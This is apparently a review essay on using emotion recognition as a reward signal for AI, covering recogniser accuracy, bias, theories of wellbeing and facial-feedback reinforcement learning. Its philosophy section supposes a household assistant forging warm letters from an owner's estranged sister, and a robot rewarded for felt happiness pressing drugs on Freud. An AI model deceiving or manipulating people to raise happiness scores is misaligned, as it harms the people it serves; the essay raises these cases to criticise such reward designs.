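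Many people in internet photographs are posing for a camera, although researchers often call these photographs "in the wild" because the lighting and angles vary. Spontaneous reactions are harder to read. For *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) filmed 121 adults watching emotional video clips. Using the face alone, their system matched the expression label, one of seven, 47% of the time, partly because many faces were labelled "neutral". Its average recall across the seven labels was only 27%, compared with about 14% for guessing. The system was trained on only about a thousand recordings, which probably explains some of the difference from the results on RAF-DB.

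The 2026 round of ABAW, a long-running contest, gives a fair picture of how accurately machines score emotion on continuous scales in everyday video. *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) reports a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.51 for valence and 0.62 for arousal from faces, compared with 0.24 and 0.20 for a simple baseline. *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (2026) reports a CCC of 0.66 for a system that combined faces with behaviour and sound.

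The Interspeech 2025 challenge was a similar contest for speech. Systems had to assign one of eight emotions to clips from podcasts, where people talk more or less naturally. MEDUSA won with 43% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single system with a macro-F1 just above 0.4 beat more than 95% of submissions. In the challenge's other task, which used continuous scores, the winning system reached a CCC of 0.68 for arousal and 0.64 for valence (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, 2025), compared with 0.64 and 0.62 for the baseline.

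Some of the difficulty lies in the labels, because no recogniser can agree with every annotator when the annotators disagree with one another. About 20,000 of the challenge's clips had no agreed label. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained their networks on how the votes divided, for example two for happy and one for neutral, instead of on the winning label alone. When they used single labels, the F1 of the networks they tested fell by about 8% on average.

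General multimodal models do moderately well. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them with questions about emotions in videos. On questions about what people in a single video were expressing, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best. It scored 70%, while guessing would score about 40%. GPT-5.4 had also helped to draft the labels, which people then checked, so the test may have favoured it. On questions about a pair of videos, the best model scored only 55%, while guessing would again score about 40%. This is discouraging for using emotion recognition as a reward, because the household assistant has to learn which of two actions left its owner happier.

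### What words and surroundings add

Emotion recognisers predict valence better from words than from tone of voice alone. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained networks on 237 hours of podcasts labelled by observers, then tested them on recordings of people talking about their own lives and feelings. For arousal, agreement with observers reached a CCC of 0.48 from sound but only 0.11 from transcripts. For valence, it was 0.42 from sound and up to 0.64 from transcripts. An assistant estimating whether its owner had a pleasant day should therefore give more weight to what the owner says about it than to how lively the owner sounds.

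Accuracy also depends on the scene around the face. Hong and colleagues used 36 videos of people building and painting a bird feeder while a robot brought them things. Observers described each person's emotions in their own words, often as "focused" or "content". A system that combined DeepFace with an object-recognition program tended to produce more negative descriptions than the observers, presumably because people frown when they concentrate. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which processed the whole scene, produced descriptions closer in meaning to the observers' than that system did (0.86 against 0.77 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning).

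This is weaker evidence that context helps than it first appears. When Gemini had to choose a single emotion word, its lead over DeepFace was not statistically significant, so most of its advantage came from describing the situation and the objects in it. Gemini's descriptions could also be too positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, those of its faster version were on average 0.58 more positive than the observers', while the face-based system's were 0.43 more negative. A model with Gemini's bias would often reward a robot for happiness that the observers did not see.

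### Observers' labels and people's own reports

In almost all of these tests, an answer is correct if it matches an observer's judgement. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) notes that hired annotators who watch recordings are the more common source of labels in this field. This is practical because the annotators judge from outward behaviour, as the program will have to.

The result is two gaps in a row, one between the program and the observers and another between the observers and the person. As an invented example, suppose a recogniser only has to say "happy" or "not happy". It matches observers 90% of the time, observers match people's own reports 60% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The recogniser then agrees with the person when both links hold, or when both fail and the errors cancel:

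0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

A recogniser that scores 90% is therefore right about the person 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Perfect agreement with observers would raise that only to 60%. If the errors are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 50% to 70%. It exceeds 60% only if the recogniser tends to disagree with observers when they are wrong, and training on observers' labels does not reward that.

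Human observers often disagree with the people they watch or read about what those people feel. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found that in customer-service chats, participants' own emotion labels agreed with those of outside annotators at only about 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

El-Tawil and colleagues tested most directly how this affects a recogniser. In one of their collections, speakers talked for about two minutes at a time and then rated their own feelings. The sound-based network that had agreed with observers about arousal at 0.48 agreed with the speakers at only 0.03. For valence, most of the models agreed with the speakers at between 0.26 and 0.34. The human observers did no better, agreeing with the speakers at about zero for arousal and 0.30 for valence. The networks had learned to match the observers' ratings fairly well, but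 those ratings were a poor guide to what the speakers reported.

Agreement was much higher when people talked about things that mattered to them. One language model agreed with speakers about valence at 0.8 on the most personally significant passages and at nearly zero on the least significant. This result is plausible but needs repeating, because the same model also judged which passages were significant, with only a spot check by the researchers. The household assistant might judge its owner's mood quite well from a conversation about the estranged sister and learn almost nothing from one about the weather.

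Observers and speakers agreed more closely in a second collection of speech, made with actors, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. But the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which put them partly in the observers' position, so acting may not explain the whole difference.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for faces. Their system matched expression labels 47% of the time but labels based on participants' own reports only 30%. Most of that gap comes from the many neutral faces. When every emotion counts equally, the system found 27% of the labelled expressions and 26% of the reported feelings, so it did poorly on both. With only three choices (positive, negative or neutral), the best system matched the self-reports 59% of the time. Another system scored 53%, but its average recall was one third, the same as a program that always gives one answer.

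Self-reports are also flawed, because people forget, flatter themselves or lack the right word, but they are still the best available check on whether a recogniser has detected a feeling or only an expression.

### Wearables and brain signals

Sensors on the body could help where the face stays blank, as when the owner is reading contentedly. Researchers have recorded heart rate, skin conductance and, through electrodes on the scalp, the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Two well-known datasets that Liu and colleagues describe have only 32 and 27 participants, partly because the equipment is expensive and awkward to use. Their own study used an eye tracker that sits in front of the viewer. Adding eye-movement and gaze data to facial data raised agreement with self-reports only slightly, from 30% to 34%.

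A watch is much easier to wear than an EEG cap, but the signals it measures also change with exercise, coffee and a warm room. A fast pulse is better evidence of arousal than of enjoyment, and the bodily changes that Barrett and colleagues reviewed vary too much within each emotion to show whether the wearer is enjoying the moment.

### Whom recognisers misread

An average score can hide large differences between groups of people. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that earlier studies found such differences in recognizing emotion, identifying people and estimating their age. Few studies seem to have tested directly whether the newest models still misread emotion more often in some groups, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

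That evidence suggests the problem has not gone away. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model judged whether two photographs showed the same person. It was right 90% of the time on average but only 80% for Asian women. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found that vision-language models tended to attribute negative personality traits to people with darker skin. A model that does this could easily read a neutral face as hostile, though the study did not test that.

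*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) used two emotion recognisers to label faces in a huge collection of images from the internet. Both gave "happiness" disproportionately to women, and "anger" and "disgust" to men. People under 30 received the labels "anger" and "disgust" less often than their share of the faces would predict, while effects of race were subtle and depended on the recogniser. These figures don't measure how often the labels were wrong, because women may really smile more in photographs that people put online, in which case the labels could be accurate. But a recogniser trained on such pictures may also learn to associate women with smiles and men with scowls.

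Culture and disability raise the same concern. A recogniser trained on expressive faces will tend to underrate the feelings of people whose culture favours restraint, and Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face of someone who feels as much as ever. When the scores serve as a reward, such errors change how much weight the AI gives each person's happiness. Suppose the household assistant serves a couple, and an evening of music pleases both equally. The wife's score rises by 0.6, but her husband's rises by only 0.1 because he has Parkinson's disease. The assistant then receives six times as much reward for pleasing her, and if their tastes differ, it will learn to play her music.

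## How well do good feelings and smiles track how well a life is going?

Even if the household assistant could read both the wife's and her husband's feelings correctly, despite his stiff face, its designers would still have to ask whether people who feel good are living well. That depends partly on what makes a life go well, a philosophical question, and partly on how often pleasant feelings come with the other things people want, which psychologists have tried to measure. Feelings and life satisfaction are correlated, but loosely enough that one can rise without the other. Few studies have compared people's faces directly with how their lives turn out. Most of them are small, and the most famous result failed to replicate.

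### Three theories of wellbeing

The usual division of theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He suggests that an objective list might count things such as knowledge and being a good parent as good for people, whether or not they want them, and things such as being deceived or manipulated as bad.

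Hedonism suits the proposal best. Jeremy Bentham, its most famous modern defender, measured a pleasure mainly by its duration and intensity, and a perfect emotion recogniser could record both. But Parfit doubts that pleasures share any distinctive feeling. Quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy feel quite different, and their common feature is that people want them while having them. On the version of hedonism he calls preference-hedonism, one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A robot rewarded for valence would have kept offering him the drugs, though preference-hedonists can say that he was better off without them.

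The theories divide most sharply over deception that nobody discovers. Suppose the assistant forges warm letters from the owner's estranged sister, and the owner is overjoyed and never finds out. Hedonists hold that the forgery is as good for the owner as a real reconciliation that feels the same. What Parfit calls the Success Theory counts all of a person's desires about their own life, so it implies that the forgery is bad for the owner, who wanted the sister back and not just the belief that she was back. Objective list theorists agree that it is bad, but they hold that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, while Success Theorists hold that deception is bad for people because they don't want it. A reward based on felt happiness would be the same for the forged letters as for real ones.

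Rewarding the robot for fulfilling desires would also cause problems. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes the user wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which is always available. If wellbeing is the sum of fulfilled desires, addicting someone to this drug improves their life. Parfit thinks this is implausible and prefers to count only global desires, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. Most people would prefer not to be addicted, even if they could always get the drug. People make a similar overall judgement when they answer questions about life satisfaction, which is one reason to prefer those questions to a smile count, as Hibbard eventually did.

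People's desires about their lives as a whole can also seem misguided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* discusses John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her. Objective list theorists can deny this because they hold that some things are good for people who neither want nor enjoy them, but critics call that view elitist.

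Parfit ends by suggesting a compromise, that what is good for someone may be to have knowledge, love and worthwhile activity while strongly wanting them. Having these things without wanting them, or wanting them without having them, would have little value. This view seems to give happiness about the right importance. It implies that a robot should treat it as a bad sign if its owner never enjoys anything, but that enjoyment alone does not show that the owner is doing well.

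### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is Nozick's (1974) *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Inside, they would believe it was really happening. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of it. In 1989 he added a case closer to ordinary life. A man takes pride in his art and his family, unaware that his critics laugh at him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. His life feels pleasant to him, but few parents would wish it on a child.

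Most people refuse the machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality. Their reasons make this result harder to interpret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who chose reality had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned duties to family, which affect whether plugging in is right but not whether it would be good for them.

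People may also just dislike giving up the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice, telling students that they were already in a machine and could leave. In one version, where the student's real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. This often-quoted result is weaker than it looks, because Nozick had said that the machine should not be compared with a terrible alternative. When De Brigard's story did not describe the life outside, students split roughly evenly, which is still far from 84%. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that such biases may explain people's reluctance to plug in.

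Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine. A small majority (55%) thought the stranger should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

Roger Crisp and Eden Lin have offered versions of the experience machine thought experiment that don't involve deciding whether to plug in. They compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine, and many people still think the real one is better. Hedonists reply that the real life also does more good for other people, so moral approval may be distorting the judgement. In one survey, more than 90% said a stranger should choose the real life, but respondents could not answer that the two were equally good.

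The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that hedonists should explain the intuition rather than deny it. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so believing that friendship and achievement matter for their own sake may make life more pleasant. That reply is reasonable, and the experience machine no longer looks like a refutation of hedonism. But people disagree about these cases, and designers who rewarded a robot only for felt happiness would be deciding the question for everyone.

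Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel without changing their view of the world. The share of people who chose it was 53%, compared with 29% for the machine. The pill raises a slightly different issue, whether feelings should suit the situation, but it is closer to what a real robot with access to drugs might offer.

Nozick also argued that the timing of happiness matters. Most people would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets less happy, even if the total is the same, and would give up some happiness to have the improving life. The discounted sum used in reinforcement learning is instead higher for the life that gets less happy, because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a life that scores 1, then 2, then 3 has a sum of 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23, while a life that scores 3, then 2, then 1 has a sum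 of 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61. Setting γ to 1 would make the two sums equal, but the improving life still wouldn't score higher.

### People who have learned to expect little

People may stop wanting what they cannot get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, calls this adaptive preference formation and asks why people's wants should decide what they get if those wants have shrunk to fit what is available. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes the economist Amartya Sen's version of the worry, which is that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still be quite happy after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies".

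People who feel happy despite serious hardship would get little help from a robot rewarded for happiness. Suppose a robot looks after its owner, who rates their happiness at 4 out of 10 because the internet is slow, and an elderly neighbour, who has lived with untreated pain for years but rates hers at 7. The robot can gain at most 3 points by helping the neighbour but up to 6 by helping the owner. Objective list theorists can say that the neighbour needs help more than the owner does. Desire theorists can say so only if she still wants treatment, or would want it if she knew what was possible.

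Outsiders can easily misjudge such cases. The philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions and would not have formed under good ones. She warns against mistaking a sensible compromise for an adaptive preference. Evidence on how common adaptive preferences are is mixed. In a British study of people born in 1970, Tania Burchardt found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. The development researcher David Clark found only limited support for the broader claim that deprived people adapt to their circumstances.

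Some adaptation is also healthy. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adapted preferences are fully rational, and that they should be judged by how the person assesses them. A pianist with arthritis who comes to love teaching may not have deceived herself. Her happiness score would be the same whether or not she had, so the assistant would have to ask her what she thinks of the change.

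### How psychologists measure wellbeing

Psychologists mostly measure wellbeing by asking people about it, and the questions and their timing vary by method. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing and how they feel. The method relies little on memory, but it interrupts people and takes effort.

The day reconstruction method is less demanding. For *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (2004), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 909 working women in Texas to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each. Researchers can then weight each episode's rating by its length. If a one-hour commute scores −1 and a two-hour dinner scores 3, the average for those three hours is (−1 + 6) ÷ 3, or about 1.7.

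Life satisfaction scales ask people for an overall judgement of their lives. The best known, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Eudaimonic scales, which take their name from Aristotle's word for flourishing, ask about things like purpose, personal growth and good relationships. They come closest to an objective list of what makes a life go well, although people still rate themselves.

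Feelings and life satisfaction correlate only moderately. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2013) reports a correlation of about 0.23 between life satisfaction and positive feelings in a worldwide Gallup survey. The survey measured feelings with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, which probably lowered the figure. Longer questionnaires often give correlations of 0.4 to 0.5.

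Measurement error makes the correlation between people's feelings and their life satisfaction look weaker than it is. Alan Krueger and David Schkade, in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (2008), asked 229 women the same questions two weeks apart. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for average feelings, measured by day reconstruction. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two figures gives a rough estimate of the correlation without measurement error. An observed 0.4 becomes 0.4 ÷ √(0.59 × 0.64), or about 0.65. That is a fairly strong relationship, but differences in feeling would still account for less than half of the variation in life satisfaction.

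Pleasant feeling and eudaimonia are closely correlated in questionnaires. In *Different Types of Well-Being?* (2016), David Disabato and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.96 between the two among 7,617 people in 109 countries, after allowing for measurement error. The correlation may be high mainly because people who give high ratings on one questionnaire also do so on another. The two differed more when Mathew White and Paul Dolan asked about single activities in *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities* (2009). People found time with children more rewarding than pleasurable, and the reverse for watching television. An assistant that rewarded itself only for people's pleasure would therefore favor activities like watching television too heavily.

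### Moments and memories

People do not remember an experience as the sum of its moments. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman had 154 patients rate their pain every minute during colonoscopies, which doctors then often did with little sedation. The procedures lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour, but patients' later ratings of the whole experience hardly depended on its length and instead followed the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes.

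Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman then ran a randomised trial, *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated their final moments at 1.7 out of 10 for pain, compared with 2.5 for the others. They also remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 compared with 4.9), even though the extra minutes had added to their discomfort.

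This makes it hard to design a happiness reward. A robot rewarded for the patient's feelings at each moment would end the procedure promptly, while one rewarded for the patient's later report would prolong it. Neither measure is obviously wrong, and the later report matters because it affects whether patients come back for their next examination.

The same split appears when people's circumstances change. Philip Brickman and colleagues, in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), found that 22 lottery winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 out of 5, barely above the 3.8 of a comparison group, while 29 paralysed accident victims rated theirs at only 3.0. Nobody had measured either group beforehand, so the study can't show how much they adapted, though many people cite it as proof that we adapt to anything. Better studies follow the same people over time. Richard Lucas, in *Long-Term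 Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), used national surveys in Germany and Britain and found that life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations after people became disabled, and recovered little in the following years. In Sweden, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that large lottery prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, but had much smaller effects on happiness. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation is a name for several different processes, which can be helpful or harmful, so designers have no single rule for how much to correct for it.

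Findings about income and happiness depend on how happiness is measured. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily feelings improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year, while their evaluation of their lives kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth then used experience sampling with 33,391 employed adults and found no plateau in feelings. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), a joint reanalysis by the two sides with Barbara Mellers as a neutral partner, found that the plateau was real, but only among the unhappiest 15% to 20% of people, whose feelings stopped improving at around $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions, and most people gave the happiest answers, so their measure could detect misery but could not separate contentment from joy. An emotion recogniser with only the labels "happy" and "not happy" would also be unable to separate them.

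Income was also only weakly related to daily feelings. Across people, the correlation between average happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09. An assistant that relied on its owner's mood would therefore learn very little about whether the owner could pay the rent.

### Can one person's 7 be compared with another's?

Two people who both rate their happiness at 7 may not feel equally good. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang developed this worry into a serious objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Survey answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" have an order, but we don't know the distances between them. Suppose everyone in one family is "pretty happy", while in another family half are "not too happy" and half are "very happy". If the answers are worth 1, 2 and 3, both families average 2. If "very happy" is worth 5 instead of 3, the divided family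 has the higher average, at 3. If only "not too happy" changes, from 1 to −2, the divided family has the lower average, at 0.5.

Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald give the best practical reply in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022). They used about 700,000 observations from Germany, Britain and Australia to test whether people's ratings of their feelings predicted what they did next. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This suggests that the steps between ratings are roughly equal for most people.

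People don't all use the life satisfaction scale in the same way. For *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (2014), Viola Angelini and colleagues asked older Europeans to rate their own lives and those of imaginary people. People in different countries rated the same imaginary lives differently, and correcting for this changed the ranking of countries considerably. Comparing one person's answers over time is safer than comparing different people's answers. But the designers of an assistant that serves a couple would still have to decide how much weight to give the wife's 7 relative to her husband's.

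### From the face to the life

It is tempting to treat the evidence as a chain. If smiles go with feelings, and feelings go with life satisfaction, then smiles should go with life satisfaction. Suppose, generously, that expression correlates with feeling at 0.6 and feeling with life satisfaction at 0.5. The correlation between expression and life satisfaction can then lie anywhere within

0.6 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.30 ± 0.69

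which is from about −0.39 to 0.99. Correlations behave like the cosines of angles between arrows. An arrow for expression points 53° away from the arrow for feeling, and an arrow for life satisfaction points 60° away from it. If they lean to the same side, they are only 7° apart and the correlation is 0.99. If they lean to opposite sides, they are 113° apart and it is −0.39.

The middle value, 0.30, is right only if smiles carry no information about life satisfaction apart from what they reveal about feeling. That could easily be false. For example, people in insecure jobs may smile more than they feel like smiling because they depend on customers' goodwill, and may also be less satisfied with their lives. Smiles would then track feeling better than they track life satisfaction. The correlation between smiles and life satisfaction is certain to be positive only if the squares of the other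 two correlations add up to more than 1. If the first is 0.6, the second has to be above 0.8.

Researchers have measured weaker links than those in this example. Given the average correlation of 0.30 between faces and reported feelings, and the OECD's 0.23, the correlation between faces and how well a life is going could be anywhere from −0.86 to almost 1. This calculation also assumes that the two figures are comparable, but some of the research on faces compares moments in one person's day, while the OECD's figure compares different people. A person who smiles most in their best moments may still smile less than a neighbour whose life is going worse. To find out how closely faces track how well people's lives are going, researchers would have to compare the two directly.

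### Smiles in photographs

In *Expressions of Positive Emotion in Women's College Yearbook Pictures* (2001), LeeAnne Harker and Keltner coded smiles in the yearbook photographs of just over a hundred women who had graduated from Mills College in California around 1960. Women with stronger Duchenne smiles reported somewhat greater wellbeing up to three decades later and were more satisfied with their marriages in their early fifties. The correlations were mostly around 0.2, which is interesting for a single photograph but far too weak to judge any one woman's life. When Jeremy Freese and colleagues did a similar study of Wisconsin high-school yearbooks in 2007, smiles did not predict later marriage or health outcomes.

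Profile pictures have given more encouraging results. J. Patrick Seder and Shigehiro Oishi found that students who smiled more intensely in their first-semester Facebook photographs were more satisfied with their lives three and a half years later (*Intensity of Smiling in Facebook Photos Predicts Future Life Satisfaction*, 2012). Their samples were small. Students with many friends also have more cheerful photographs to choose from, so the intensity of a smile may partly reflect how many friends a student has.

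In *Smile Intensity in Photographs Predicts Longevity* (2010), Ernest Abel and Michael Kruger rated the smiles of 230 professional baseball players in photographs from 1952. Among the players who had since died, those with no smile had lived to 72.9 on average, those with a partial smile to 75.0 and those with a full smile to 79.9. The result received wide press coverage, but when Michael Dufner and colleagues repeated the work in 2018 with a larger set of players, they found no reliable link between smile intensity and lifespan.

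### Phones and cameras

Phones and cameras can collect signals over a much longer period than a single photograph covers, without anyone having to answer questions. *StudentLife* (2014), by Rui Wang and colleagues, tracked the phones of 48 Dartmouth College students for ten weeks. Students whose phones picked up less conversation tended to be more depressed. Conversation reflects how much company the students had, which may be more useful than their expressions for judging how well their lives were going.

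Facebook once published a "Gross National Happiness" index based on the positive and negative words in users' posts. It rose on holidays such as Christmas, when people write "happy" whether or not they like their lives. N. Wang, Michal Kosinski and colleagues compared the index with life satisfaction scores collected from users over a year and found that the two did not rise together (*Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?*, 2014).

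Smiles can also fail to show satisfaction with something as brief as a lecture. *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* found no significant link between overall satisfaction and time spent with the lip corners raised in either of two groups of 39, one watching live and the other watching a recording. In the live group, people who smiled longer were, if anything, slightly less satisfied. People in that group who blinked for longer were more satisfied, but this link didn't appear in the recording group. Because the study tested seven facial movements in each group, one such result could easily be chance.

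### The married couples study

In December 2026, Prada reported in *Researchers Use AI Facial Tracking To Spot Unhappy Marriages* that software had sorted couples into happy and unhappy groups by analyzing their faces. The underlying paper is Fora, Miville and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing multidimensional facial synchrony for relationship quality detection*. Its data came from about 150 couples filmed between 2015 and 2017 as they discussed personal topics. Only 27 couples had at least 60 seconds in which the software could track both faces at once, and the analysis used one minute of footage from each of these couples.

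The software estimated 20 facial movements 25 times a second. For each movement, Fora and colleagues multiplied the husband's score by the wife's at every instant and added up the results over a short window, which they moved forward four seconds at a time. This gave each couple a profile of how their faces moved together. A program then placed couples with similar profiles near each other on a map and divided them into two groups, without using the couples' answers about their marriages.

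These answers came from six questions, with a maximum score of 90 for the two partners together. The researchers counted 14 couples with scores below 80 as distressed or at risk and 13 with higher scores as satisfied. They chose 80 partly after seeing how the scores fell on the map, which makes the match look better than it would with a cut-off chosen in advance. The cut-off is also high. A couple scoring 78 counted as distressed or at risk, although the paper mentions a clinical threshold of 29 out of 45 for one partner.

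The main reported success is a "silhouette score" of 0.80, compared with 0.46 for an older method. This score measures how neatly the couples fall into two clusters, not how often the clusters match the state of their marriages. According to Prada, the software grouped half of the happy couples with the unhappy ones. Even if it grouped every distressed couple correctly, it would have classified roughly three-quarters of the 27 couples correctly, while labeling every couple distressed would have been correct for 52% of them.

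The synchrony measure is also flawed because it multiplies the partners' raw scores, which makes it high whenever both faces are very active, even if they aren't responding to each other. Partners who both smile steadily at 50 for three readings score 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500, while partners whose smiles rise and fall in perfect step, at 0, 10 and 0, score only 100. The software may therefore have separated expressive couples from restrained ones, and the simultaneous eye closing it found in some happy couples may reflect how often both partners blinked or looked down.

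Fora and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and call for more couples and longer recordings. They present it as an alternative to time-consuming questionnaires, although the questionnaire they used had six questions.

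## What has happened when machines were trained on emotion signals?

Researchers have trained machines on people's expressions since at least 2007, and the machines have usually learned what the reward encouraged. In the early experiments, facial expressions mostly served as feedback for teaching a robot or a program some other task. Newer systems are language models whose goal is to raise an emotion score, which usually comes from another language model playing a user. Very little of this work checked how real people felt after talking to the trained system, and none of it reports how their lives went afterwards.

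### Teaching a task with the face

In one of the first experiments, Joost Broekens had a person watch a simulated robot learn a task in a simple environment. Software read the person's face and added a fixed reward for positive expressions and a fixed punishment for negative ones. The robot learned significantly faster than one without an observer. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that the robot also received ordinary rewards for its task, and that nine stickers on the observer's face helped the software read it. The experiment therefore did not test whether facial expressions could replace the task rewards.

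At a science museum in Amsterdam, Li and colleagues had 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 train a program to play Infinite Mario, a version of the Mario video game, by pressing keys to approve or disapprove of its behaviour. The program used a method called TAMER, in which an agent learns to predict its trainer's approval and has no other reward. People who train such agents press keys often at first but seldom later, so a camera that captured their reactions would be useful. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the program, but only the key presses did, because the software could not read faces accurately enough in real time outside a laboratory.

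The researchers then used recordings of 498 visitors to train a neural network to predict from a visitor's face whether they were pressing the positive or the negative key. In a simulation, an agent could learn from these predictions alone, and the researchers concluded that a strong prediction model would make faces significantly more useful. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who thought their faces counted, because those visitors exaggerated their expressions. To get the same benefit, the owner of the household assistant would also have to exaggerate their expressions.

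Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, studied people's spontaneous reactions. They had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay rose with the taxi's points, and the researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. A neural network learned to estimate the probability of each possible reward from face and head movements. It then used live reactions to improve the taxi's driving. It could also estimate from reactions how well a robot sorted rubbish, a task it had not been trained on.

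The signal was faint, though. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. Their average rank correlation with the true order was 0.21, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, versus 50% for guessing. The best of the six got about 78% right. Also, the network was trained with the taxi's points as labels, so it learned what a face reveals about money won or lost, which is much narrower than happiness.

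Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel (2022), in *Teaching Drones on the Fly*, used emotion labels directly. Their volunteers taught an imitation drone, which was really a web page playing videos of flights, to find the right object for each of three commands. After each flight, the volunteer had five seconds to look pleased or displeased. A recogniser gave a probability for each of seven expressions, and the reward was a weighted sum, in which a neutral face counted for nothing:

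r = 3 × P(happy) + P(surprised) − 2 × P(disgusted) − 2 × P(afraid) − 3 × P(angry) − 3 × P(sad)

A face scored as 60% happy, 30% neutral and 10% sad would give a reward of 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. The researchers chose the weights. A given score for sadness lowers the reward by as much as the same score for happiness raises it, and fear lowers it less than anger or sadness does.

The drone learned all three commands in 57% of the 21 sessions and two of them in another 19%. It kept any action that scored above zero and moved on from any that scored below, so an accurate "good" or "bad" button could have taught it each command in at most three attempts. Some failures therefore probably came from misread faces, although volunteers could also stop early.

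Facial expressions may be more useful as a supplement to button presses. In Li and colleagues' face valuing method, an agent learned from one user's face which grip to choose, so it needed less explicit feedback. That user had practised, however, so the result may not carry over to the museum's visitors.

### Rewarding the reaction itself

A robot that tells jokes is closer to Hibbard's proposal, because the listener's reaction is the purpose of the task. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, gave a robot 108 jokes of three types, along with grimaces and sound effects. Its reward was

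R = ½ × S + ½ × L

where S is the average probability that the listener is smiling, measured from the punchline onwards, and L is the corresponding average for detected laughter. In a study with 24 participants, the robot learned to tell jokes significantly better than a version that did not learn. It had to learn quickly, because listeners seemed to form an opinion of the robot early and keep it. This is good evidence that the proposal can work for amusement, but it tells us much less about quieter feelings such as contentment.

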